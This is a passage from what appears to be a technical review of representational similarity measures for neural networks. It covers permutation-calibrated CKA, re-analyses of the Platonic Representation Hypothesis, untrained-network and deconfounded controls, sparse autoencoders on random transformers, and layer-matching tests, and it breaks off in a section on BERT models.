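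If the pairing of rows carries no information, the observed score is equally likely to have any rank in the list, so it exceeds $\tau$ at most 5 percent of the time. Shuffling leaves each network's width and the correlations between its units unchanged, so the method needs no formula for the chance level and works for any score with a known maximum.

Calibration also corrects the scores of networks that do share something. Suppose each unit in $X$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with one unit in $Y$, and the units are otherwise independent and have equal variance. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA is $\rho^2$. With $n$ inputs, the reasoning that gave the chance level $d/(n+d)$ now gives

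$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{n\rho^2+d}{n+d}.$$

If the true value, $\rho^2$, is 0.25 and there are 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.33 for layers of 128 units, 0.63 for 1,024 units and 0.92 for 8,192 units. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the layers widen, however small $\rho$ is. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus the chance level recovers $\rho^2$ in every case. The calibrated score is slightly lower than $\rho^2$ because $\tau$ is slightly above the average shuffled score.

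### Why deeper models find better matches

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so many compare every pair of layers and report the best match, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer model and a 40-layer model have 960. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 960 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but adding layers can never lower the maximum.

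Gröger and colleagues derive a bound that does not assume independence. For $M$ pairs of layers whose chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. Deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises $\mu$, so large models gain twice.

When a researcher reports the best score across all pairs of layers, the control has to include the search for that score. For each shuffle, the researcher recomputes the whole grid and keeps the highest score, then sets the critical value from these maxima. Westfall and Young described this approach in 1993 for experiments that test many hypotheses at once. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best calibrated score does not correct for the search. Each unrelated pair has up to a 5 percent chance of exceeding its own critical value, so about seven of 144 could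 do so by chance, and the best score would come from one of those.

Every layer has to receive the same shuffle. In a real network the scores of neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, and separate shuffles would remove that correlation. The shuffled search would then include more independent attempts than the real one, which would set the critical value too high.

### Tests with no signal and with a planted signal

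Gröger and colleagues first tried the method on random matrices, the negative control from the previous section. Calibrated scores stayed at 0 for every width and number of inputs, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5 percent. To test the correction for depth, they built pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of independent random numbers, with each layer eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The highest uncalibrated CKA rose with the number of layers. The highest score still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately, and stopped rising only when they repeated the whole search for each shuffle.

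In their tests with a planted signal, uncalibrated scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 even when noise hid the signal, while calibrated scores fell to nearly 0. They tried signals in 1, 5 or 10 directions, and signals in more directions remained detectable under more noise. Calibrated CKA scores closely matched debiased CKA.

On real vision models, the correction grew with width as the theory predicts. For pairs of models from the same family, measured on the same 1,024 images, the critical value had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers.

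### The re-analysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then applied the calibration to the setting of the original study. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 captioned images. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the best score over all layer pairs correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

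| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The nearest-neighbour scores barely changed because their chance level is low. With a critical value of 0.015, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.147. The trend in CKA and Procrustes weakened a great deal, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. That correlation is also less certain than one from 204 independent pairs would be, because the pairs reuse the same 12 language models. Comparisons between video and language models showed a similar contrast. Calibrated CKA had no trend, while the nearest-neighbour score rose for the two larger video models.

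Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to each other. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The calibration removed most of the trend for similarity to increase with model capability, which is what "convergence" means here. It did not show that vision and language models lack global similarity, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above their shuffled versions on both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) similarly reports that a global component shared by vision models survives this kind of shuffled control.

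Gröger and colleagues also concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They based this on CKA with a kernel that counts two inputs as similar only if they are extremely close. At the narrowest setting, the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. But with such a narrow kernel, each input resembles almost nothing except itself, so the similarity tables look alike for any two networks, and uncalibrated scores were indeed close to 1. This test could hardly have detected agreement about distances, so a calibrated score near zero is weak evidence against it.

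### Whether the correction can hide a trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a genuine trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi, Han and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations, without comparing models. The best score expected by chance grows with the effective dimension of the layers, so the correction is larger for some models than for others.

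This correction can lower a model's score because of a layer that had no part in the match. Suppose a vision model gets a CKA of 0.50 with one layer of a language model, where shuffled scores reach 0.10, and 0.45 with another layer, where they reach 0.40. The observed maximum comes from the first layer, but the shuffled maximum comes from the second. The calibrated result is (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 0.17, whereas the first layer by itself would have received (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.44. If larger models are more likely to contain a layer like the second, they lose more to the correction.

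This does not break the statistical guarantee, which only limits how often unrelated models get a positive score. But a trend requires comparing the calibrated maxima of different models as amounts of similarity, and the guarantee does not justify that comparison.

Debiased CKA already has a chance level of about 0 for any single pair of layers, whatever their width. The fall in its correlation in the table, from 0.65 to −0.01, must therefore come mostly from the correction for the search, which is the disputed step.

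One remedy is to choose the layers in advance. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The finding is modest, because a trend can keep its sign and still be weak, but it means the flat line in the re-analysis does not settle that question.

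### Neighbours, trees and distances

Another objection is that the re-analysis changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences.

You and colleagues also used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. They tested the same 204 pairs and used 500 shuffles to calibrate the search over layers. All 204 pairs were significant, and the score generally rose with model capability, as the nearest-neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They concluded that models converge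 globally as well as locally when convergence is judged only by which inputs are connected.

The near-perfect correlation arises because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would create a loop containing a longer link from the same input, and removing the longer link would give a shorter tree. Much of the supposedly global tree therefore consists of links between nearest neighbours. In the vision-language pairs that Shi and colleagues studied, these made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees had in common. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the study did not establish a trend with model size. The tree results therefore add little evidence of global convergence beyond what the nearest-neighbour score had already provided.

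The second half of the experiment is more informative. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and tree links but gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X-\log D_Y\rvert}{t}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two distances, after adjusting for each model's overall scale, and $t$ is the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 for $t=1$, 0.39 for $t=0.1$ and almost 0 for $t=0.01$.

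At these three tolerances, the nearest-neighbour score kept on average 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 percent of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 percent. Some decline is automatic, because a stricter tolerance penalises any mismatch more, but the scores also rose less with model capability at stricter tolerances. This supports the conclusion Gröger and colleagues drew from the narrow kernel, that more capable models increasingly place the same inputs near each other but converge much less on the distances between them.

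### Larger sets of images

In a set of only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of an image may not be very similar to it. If the image shows a car and the set contains only one other car, that car will be a neighbour in both a vision model and a language model, for lack of alternatives. With a million images, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a car of the same make in the language model.

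Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set of candidate neighbours. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, the score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA was 0.135 for $k=10$ and 0.058 for $k=1$. With 15 million pairs, the scores were 0.008 and 0.001.

Both of the later scores are still far above chance, which for ten neighbours among 15 million is less than one in a million. The agreement at either size would therefore pass a shuffled control, so such a control could not have revealed this problem. Koepke and colleagues used positive controls instead. When they enlarged the set in the same way for pairs of models of the same modality, the scores fell by at most a factor of two between 1,024 and a million inputs. For $k=1$, the score for two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62. Fine-grained agreement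 is thus possible in very large sets, but vision and language models mostly lack it. Using captions of about 500 words, generated for each image by a language model, raised the vision-language scores but did not prevent the decline.

The cross-modal score was stable when $k$ grew with the set so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent of inputs. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs also cover about 1 percent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement in the earlier studies was coarse and mostly reflects broad categories. The trend with language-model capability disappeared for $k=10$ among a million inputs and returned when $k$ was again 1 percent of the set.

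Shi and colleagues agree that the decline is at least partly an effect of scale, because in a denser set the tenth-nearest neighbour is closer. On this view, the small set tests whether two models resemble each other loosely and the large set tests whether they do so closely, so a pair can pass the first test and fail the second.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They fitted a line to 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the similarity scores of 36 recent ones. The line had some predictive value when they measured capability by how well models predict text or complete everyday descriptions. When they used four tests of knowledge and reasoning instead, the line did worse than guessing the new models' average similarity score. Similarity to DINOv2 seemed to have levelled off.

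Their last experiments suggest that models share more than local structure. They used photographs from ImageNet with detailed captions, and calibrated the scores against shuffled data, repeating the search over layers for each shuffle. CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of CKA between two vision models. For representational similarity analysis, the figure was only 51 to 58 percent, because that method uses the rank order of every distance, whereas CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions. For one typical pair of models, the top three principal components accounted for 80 percent of CKA. Vision and language models apparently share a broad layout of the main categories but arrange the details differently. "Global" and "local" are poor labels here, since CKA, a global measure, and the nearest-neighbour score on a small set both reflect the broad layout.

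Even a nearest-neighbour score that passes the shuffled control can depend heavily on how the researcher assembled the data, and calibration does not fix this. When Koepke and colleagues gave each caption up to 12 matching images, the score for $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because each image's nearest neighbours were now other images for the same caption. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66.

### How much agreement the hypothesis requires

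Whether these results count against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues considered CKA too strict for their purpose. Their looser version may require only agreement about which inputs are neighbours, and the shuffled control left their evidence almost unchanged on sets of about 1,000 inputs.

Their theoretical argument predicts more. It concerns idealised networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two observations in such a network equals a constant plus their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If images and texts were both complete records of the same events, pointwise mutual information would be the same for both. The two tables of dot products would then differ only by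 a constant, which centring removes, so linear CKA would be exactly 1. CKA therefore tests this version of the claim directly, while agreement about neighbours is only one of its weaker consequences.

Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real captions leave out much of what an image contains and that this would limit agreement between vision and language models, but they did not know whether the limit mattered in practice. The experiments with detailed captions suggest that it does, but that missing information does not fully explain the low agreement. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between models of the same modality.

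*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that measures based on covariance cannot distinguish the activations that determine what a network represents from those that merely correlate with them. It proposes studying how networks use their representations in tasks, which shuffled controls cannot show.

### Inputs that come in groups

Permutation calibration also assumes that if the two representations are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally probable. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It holds when the researcher draws the inputs independently, even if many belong to the same category. It fails when inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video or several photographs of one object.

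In extreme cases, the error can be large. Suppose a dataset of 1,024 images contains only 32 different pictures, each repeated 32 times, and two unrelated networks assign 128 random numbers to each picture. Because there are only 32 distinct inputs, the CKA of the two networks is about 0.8 by chance. Shuffling all 1,024 rows separates the copies of each picture, and the score drops to about 0.02. The calibrated score for these unrelated networks is therefore still about 0.8.

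For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which preserve the groups. In this example, the researcher would move all 32 copies of a picture together. The shuffled scores would then also be about 0.8, and the calibrated score would usually be 0. Wikipedia images drawn at random from a collection of millions contain few such groups, so this is probably not a serious problem for the 204 pairs. It matters more for video and for brain recordings in which volunteers see the same picture several times.

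## Untrained networks and the effect of shared inputs

Two untrained networks given the same photographs can score higher on similarity than a shuffled control. If two photographs both show mostly blue sky, their pixels are similar, and even a network with random weights will usually give them similar activations. An untrained network is a stricter control than shuffling because it keeps the inputs and architecture and removes only the learning.

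### What random layers preserve

Suppose a linear layer has $d$ units, and every weight is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For any two inputs, the product of a unit's two activations equals, on average, the dot product of the inputs themselves. Summed over all units, the layer's table of dot products is therefore roughly $d$ times the table for the raw inputs. A second random layer has nearly the same table. With unlimited inputs, the CKA of the two layers is about

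$$\frac{d}{d+\gamma+1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective dimension of the inputs. If $\gamma$ is 10, two random layers of 64 units have a CKA of about 0.85, and two layers of 512 units have about 0.98. Debiasing does not lower these scores, because the agreement is real. Shuffling the rows lowers the debiased score to about 0. A standard nonlinearity distorts the table, but in wide layers it does so in almost the same way in both networks, so they still agree.

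Chun and colleagues used such a pair, their two simulated populations of neurons, as a positive control, but a researcher who wants to know what two networks learned would use the same pair as a negative control.

The problem is smaller when one network takes images as input and the other takes captions, since the inputs share no pixels. It is largest for two vision models or two language models, especially in their early layers.

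### Trained networks against untrained ones

Kornblith and colleagues used untrained networks to check whether networks trained on different datasets learn similar representations. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and left another ten untrained. They then compared the same layer across networks, using test images from each dataset in turn. The early layers of the two trained groups were similar to each other but much less similar to those of the untrained networks.

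This is good evidence that the similarity came from training. If the trained networks had merely preserved the structure of the pixels, they should also have resembled the untrained networks, which preserve much of that structure. The argument would hold even if two untrained networks closely resembled each other, because their similarity could come from the pixels and the trained networks' similarity from something else.

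Armenta ran the same kind of control on the next-to-last layers of three ImageNet classifiers, comparing each trained network with a randomly initialised copy of its architecture. Debiased CKA between the trained and untrained networks was 0.010 for ResNet-152, 0.058 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for GoogLeNet, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 between different trained architectures. The structure an untrained network retains at this depth can therefore explain very little of the similarity between trained ones. The control scores come from 2,048 images and have no confidence intervals, but the gap is wide. Bures similarity separated the cases less well, giving 0.383 for trained and untrained GoogLeNet, about 0.1 below its lowest score for two different trained architectures.

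### Regressing out the inputs

One can try to remove the inputs' contribution from a similarity score instead of comparing the score with a baseline. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats the similarity of the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two networks look alike. Its correction has four steps.

1. Compute the table of dot products between inputs for each network, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and for the raw input, $K_0$.
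2. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits each network's table. For $K_1$ the coefficient is

$$\hat\alpha_1=\frac{\langle K_0,K_1\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$

where the brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results.

3. Subtract the fitted part, which leaves $K_1-\hat\alpha_1K_0$ and $K_2-\hat\alpha_2K_0$.
4. Set any negative eigenvalues of these remainders to zero, since CKA needs tables that could have come from real activations, and compute CKA.

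The result, deconfounded CKA, still does not change under rotation or uniform scaling. It is unrelated to debiased CKA. Cui and colleagues also apply the first three steps to representational similarity analysis, using tables of distances.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred tables, so the correction resembles a partial correlation. Let $c_{12}$ be the CKA between the two networks, and let $c_{10}$ and $c_{20}$ be each network's CKA with the raw input. Without the eigenvalue step, the corrected score is

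$$\frac{c_{12}-c_{10}c_{20}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{10}^2)(1-c_{20}^2)}}.$$

Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made the two networks in the random pair by taking a trained network and adding heavy noise to every weight, with different noise for each network. The other pair was a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Ordinary CKA rated the random pair as more similar, with a score of 0.99 compared with 0.95 for the trained pair. Deconfounding reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

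If both networks in a pair are equally close to the input, then by the formula, the fall from 0.99 to 0.43 implies that each random network has a CKA of about 0.99 with the raw pixels. The corrected score is therefore based on only about 2 percent of the squared size of each random network's table, compared with about 18 percent for the trained pair. Some of the remaining 0.43 may be the finite-sample bias described earlier. With 20 images, ordinary CKA between unrelated data sets is about 0.43 if their effective dimension is 15.

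Cui and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether the correction helps tell trained pairs from random ones. They trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and compared each with the ImageNet network. They counted a pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper end of the range containing 95 percent of scores for random pairs. Their preprint gives results for two kinds of random network, one with very large random weights and one with the trained weights shuffled within each layer.

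| Block of the network | CKA, large random weights | CKA, shuffled weights | Deconfounded CKA, large random weights | Deconfounded CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction made a large difference in blocks 3 and 4 and almost none in later blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers do differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. Another possibility is that subtracting a multiple of the pixel table no longer removes the inputs' influence after many nonlinear layers. When they subtracted the previous layer's table instead, detection in block 5 rose from 4 to 78 percent against shuffled weights but stayed at 0 against large random weights.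 They did not make this their main method, because it discards everything earlier layers contributed.

The correction also changed comparisons between datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the language model XLM-RoBERTa to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each version with the original model. They expected the model to change more for languages that differ more from English, the largest source of its training data. Ordinary CKA tended to give the opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models. After deconfounding, the correlation was 0.72. They attribute the ordinary CKA result to measuring the Russian model on Russian sentences, whose structure made both models' representations look alike. For image models fine-tuned on photographs, clip art, sketches or doodles, deconfounding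 raised the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.75. Each correlation is based on only four languages or image types, and the expected order is an assumption about how fine-tuning works.

Another test added increasing noise to a trained network and checked whether the scores fell in the right order across 19 kinds of image corruption. Deconfounding raised the share of steps ordered correctly with statistical confidence from 18 to 29 percent for CKA, and from 16 to 23 percent for representational similarity analysis. It barely improved how well CKA predicted which networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

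Cui and colleagues expect ordinary and deconfounded CKA to lead to similar conclusions for networks trained on the same dataset from different starting weights. In their check, both scores matched each layer to the layer at the same depth in the other network. The confound therefore matters most when the inputs change between comparisons, or when someone reads a high score in an early layer as evidence of learning.

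### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Shared inputs can also make networks appear to share concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They tested whether the usual measures of autoencoder quality could distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones.

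For each autoencoder they sampled 100 latents. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, was given passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of what the passages had in common. It then used the description to predict whether marked words in a set of passages activated the latent. A latent scores well if these predictions are accurate.

In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The randomised versions of the smallest models did relatively worse. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Like shuffling, this control breaks the link to the input. Its scores were near chance, well below those of a randomised network given real text.

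Their explanation starts from the idea that text already has a sparse structure, since only a few of the many possible concepts occur at any point. Suppose an input vector is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of concept strengths that are mostly zero, the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A random layer $W$ turns this into

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

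The directions change but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder might still recover it. Random layers may also add sparsity. In simulations, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before this step, the sparse data was much easier for autoencoders to compress than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. The experiments do not establish which effect is larger in transformers.

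The trained and random models did have different kinds of latents. In the random models, many latents responded to a single token (a word or word fragment), such as "trainers" or "tasks". One latent in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

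Heap and colleagues did not compare models with each other, but their result weakens a common argument for shared features. Two untrained transformers with different random weights could each yield a latent for "trainers". Both latents would be active on the same inputs, so the models would share a feature by Lindsey and colleagues' definition. Good descriptions of the latents would not reveal that neither model had learned the concept. Evidence that two models learned the same concept should therefore involve latents that untrained models lack, such as one that responds to many different phrases with a common meaning.

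The result does not show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They also cite earlier work where description scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more broadly whether these autoencoders beat random baselines.

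### What to randomise

"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version of the control removes something different.

| Control | What it keeps besides inputs and architecture | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting weights | The scale chosen for the start of training | All effects of training, including changes in the size of the weights |
| Weights redrawn with the trained mean and variance | The average and spread of each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights and the exact shape of their distribution |
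| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | The exact set of weight values | Their arrangement |
| Training on random labels | The training procedure and the need to fit the data | The relation between inputs and their correct labels |

The choice of control can decide the result. In block 3 of Cui and colleagues' experiment, ordinary CKA detected every trained pair when the control had shuffled weights, and none when it had large random weights. The shuffled control was therefore less strict, even though it preserved the trained weight values. Heap and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Models with weights redrawn to keep the mean and variance of each trained matrix gave results closer to the trained models than models with the original starting weights did. They suspect that the size of the weights in each layer matters, because it controls how activations grow through the network.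 None of these controls is always the strictest, so a claim that depends on learning should ideally hold against more than one.

Comparing networks trained on random labels tests a narrower claim, that networks are similar because they learned the real classes. A network can memorise arbitrary labels, and doing so changes its weights a great deal, so two such networks can share effects of training that are unrelated to the real classes. They need different random labels, or they will also share the labels they memorised.

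### Structure that training did not create

All these controls rest on the assumption that anything found in an untrained network is uninteresting, which is not always true. As Heap and colleagues note, Zhong and Andreas showed in 2024 that a transformer can learn surprising algorithmic abilities when only its embeddings are trained and its other weights stay random. One could also argue that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving or sharpening the structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder describes this computation correctly.

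Removing the structure of the inputs from the comparison can hide real similarity. Suppose two trained networks each have a CKA of 0.9 with the raw pixels and 0.81 with each other. The partial-correlation formula gives 0, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. Yet both networks arrange the images in much the same way, and both may have kept the pixel structure because it helps with the task. A deconfounded score of 0 means only that they share nothing beyond what the pixels explain. Cui and colleagues say that their correction is unsuitable for some questions in neuroscience, where researchers want to include the input structure in the comparison.

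Subtracting an untrained pair's score is harder still to justify. In the last three blocks of the ResNets, the trained pairs had much lower CKA than the random pairs, so subtraction would give a negative number, which makes no sense as an amount of shared structure. One likely reason for the random pairs' higher scores is that the angles between inputs shrink from layer to layer in a deep random network. The images then differ mainly in how strongly they activate the network as a whole, and these differences can be very similar in two random networks. Training replaces this simple pattern with a richer one, which can lower the score even if the networks share more learned structure.

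It is therefore safer to report scores for trained, untrained and mixed pairs separately. Even together, these scores cannot show whether a network uses the structure that comes from its inputs. Stitching can test this by attaching trained later layers to random early ones and measuring the drop in accuracy.

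## Different seeds and matching layers as positive controls

The first methods often showed little similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Such networks seem like a natural positive control because they share an architecture and training data and usually reach similar accuracy, so researchers had to work out whether the methods were wrong or the networks really differed.

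### Early findings of difference

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained networks from different seeds and tried to match their units, first one to one and then in groups. The networks shared a core set of features, but some rarer features appeared in only one of them.

Comparing single units can hide a match between networks. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks from different seeds to reproduce four simple functions. The most active units in the two networks looked unrelated, but the directions that SVCCA found were nearly identical. For CIFAR-10 image classifiers, however, Kornblith and colleagues took the earlier SVCCA results as a sign that the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds have little in common. They got similar results when they ran SVCCA themselves.

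Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, used a stricter definition of a match. Let $z_x$ be the list of a unit's activations on all inputs. A set of units $X$ in one network matches a set $Y$ in the other if weighted sums of the units in $Y$ can reproduce every unit in $X$ to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and vice versa:

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x,\mathrm{span}(Y))\le\varepsilon\lVert z_x\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{dist}(z_y,\mathrm{span}(X))\le\varepsilon\lVert z_y\rVert$$

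To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the units and removes any that fail the condition. Each removal makes the other network's units harder to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats this step until every remaining unit passes. The score is the fraction of units that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In deep networks, the similarity score was almost 0 for most convolutional layers. It was often higher near the input and the output, which they attributed to the networks having the same images and the same correct answers. They ended by asking whether the networks had learned different representations or their own measure was a bad one.

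The measure is harsh. Suppose 10 percent of every unit's squared length is unique to its own network. The best weighted sum of the other network's units differs from the unit by at least $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, of the unit's length. With a tolerance of 0.3, no unit qualifies and the score is 0, although each network may predict almost 90 percent of the other's activity.

### The layer-matching test

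Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to know how similar two seeds are. For each layer of one network, the researcher finds the most similar layer of the other. A sound method should pick the layer at the same depth. If $S(A_i,B_j)$ is the similarity between layer $i$ of network A and layer $j$ of network B, accuracy is the share of layers for which

$$\arg\max_j S(A_i,B_j)=i.$$

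The experiment used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The test covered every pair of networks and excluded the final layer. Picking one of the remaining nine layers at random would find the matching layer 11 percent of the time.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, three widths | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |
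| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Most methods in the CCA family did no better than guessing, and changing how many principal components SVCCA keeps did not help. The numerator of CKA alone also did badly, so a large part of CKA's success comes from correcting for the overall size of each layer's activations.

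The 1.4 percent for plain CCA is well below chance, which suggests that CCA systematically gives the wrong layers higher scores. Layer width is a likely reason. If every position in the image counts as a separate unit, the first layer of this network has 16,384 units and the last convolutional layer has 2,304. On the 50,000 training images, the chance formula for CCA's mean squared correlation predicts a score of about 0.05 between the last convolutional layer and an unrelated layer of the same width, but 0.33 if the unrelated layer is as wide as the first. CCA would therefore tend to give the wide early layers higher scores whatever they contained.

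### Transformers and other architectures

Kornblith and colleagues got different results when they repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. They compared the 12 sublayers of each encoder, using 75,804 tokens and taking activations at four points within a sublayer. Every measure did much better than the 8 percent expected from guessing. At three of the four points, PWCCA beat linear CKA. This fits the explanation above, because all the sublayers have the same width and so none has an advantage by chance. The failure on convolutional networks may be due as much to the ratio of units to inputs as to how CCA defines similarity.

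Later researchers ran the same test on other networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, used five copies each of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

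| Networks | Guessing | Linear CKA | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-layer convolutional (Kornblith and colleagues) | 11% | 99% | 11% | 10–15% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 (Balogh and Jelasity) | 12.5% | 96% | 12.5% | – | – |
| Translation encoder (Kornblith and colleagues) | 8% | 74–96% | 87–96% | 76–91% | 37–84% |
| GPT-2 small (Leask and colleagues) | 8% | 69% | – | 50% | 16% |
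| GPT-2 medium (Leask and colleagues) | 4% | 61% | – | 44% | 7% |
| ViT-Ti (Balogh and Jelasity) | 8.3% | 35% | 8.3% | – | – |

CKA's near-perfect record thus comes largely from convolutional networks. On ViT-Ti it picked the wrong layer about two times in three. PWCCA's scores in the two rows from Balogh and Jelasity are exactly one in eight and one in twelve. The two architectures have eight and twelve blocks, so a method that named the same block every time would get the same scores. The Procrustes distance scored only 19 and 18 percent. All three measures were always right when the researchers matched a network's layers to themselves, but this test is very easy because a layer compared with itself gets a perfect score. Balogh and Jelasity also ran both tests on stitching, and those results belong with the other evidence on stitching.

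On GPT-2, the best method was one that Leask and colleagues designed themselves. It builds a dictionary of example activations for each layer and counts how many examples come from the same places in the text. It found the right layer 88 percent of the time in the small model and 89 percent in the medium one.

Low accuracy on a transformer may be only a minor failure. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers can be very similar, yet the test penalises confusing layer 6 with layer 7 as heavily as confusing layer 1 with layer 12. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) therefore also reports how fast similarity falls as two layers get further apart. The paper's own measure compares how layers respond to small changes in the input, and its accuracy depends on which changes the researcher considers.

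### Distances within and between BERT models

Ding and colleagues set a harder test, using five pairs of BERT language models pretrained from different seeds. For each pair, they compared every layer of the first model with every layer of both, then averaged the results over the pairs. A measure passes if it shows a layer to be closer to its counterpart in the other model than to more distant layers of its own model.

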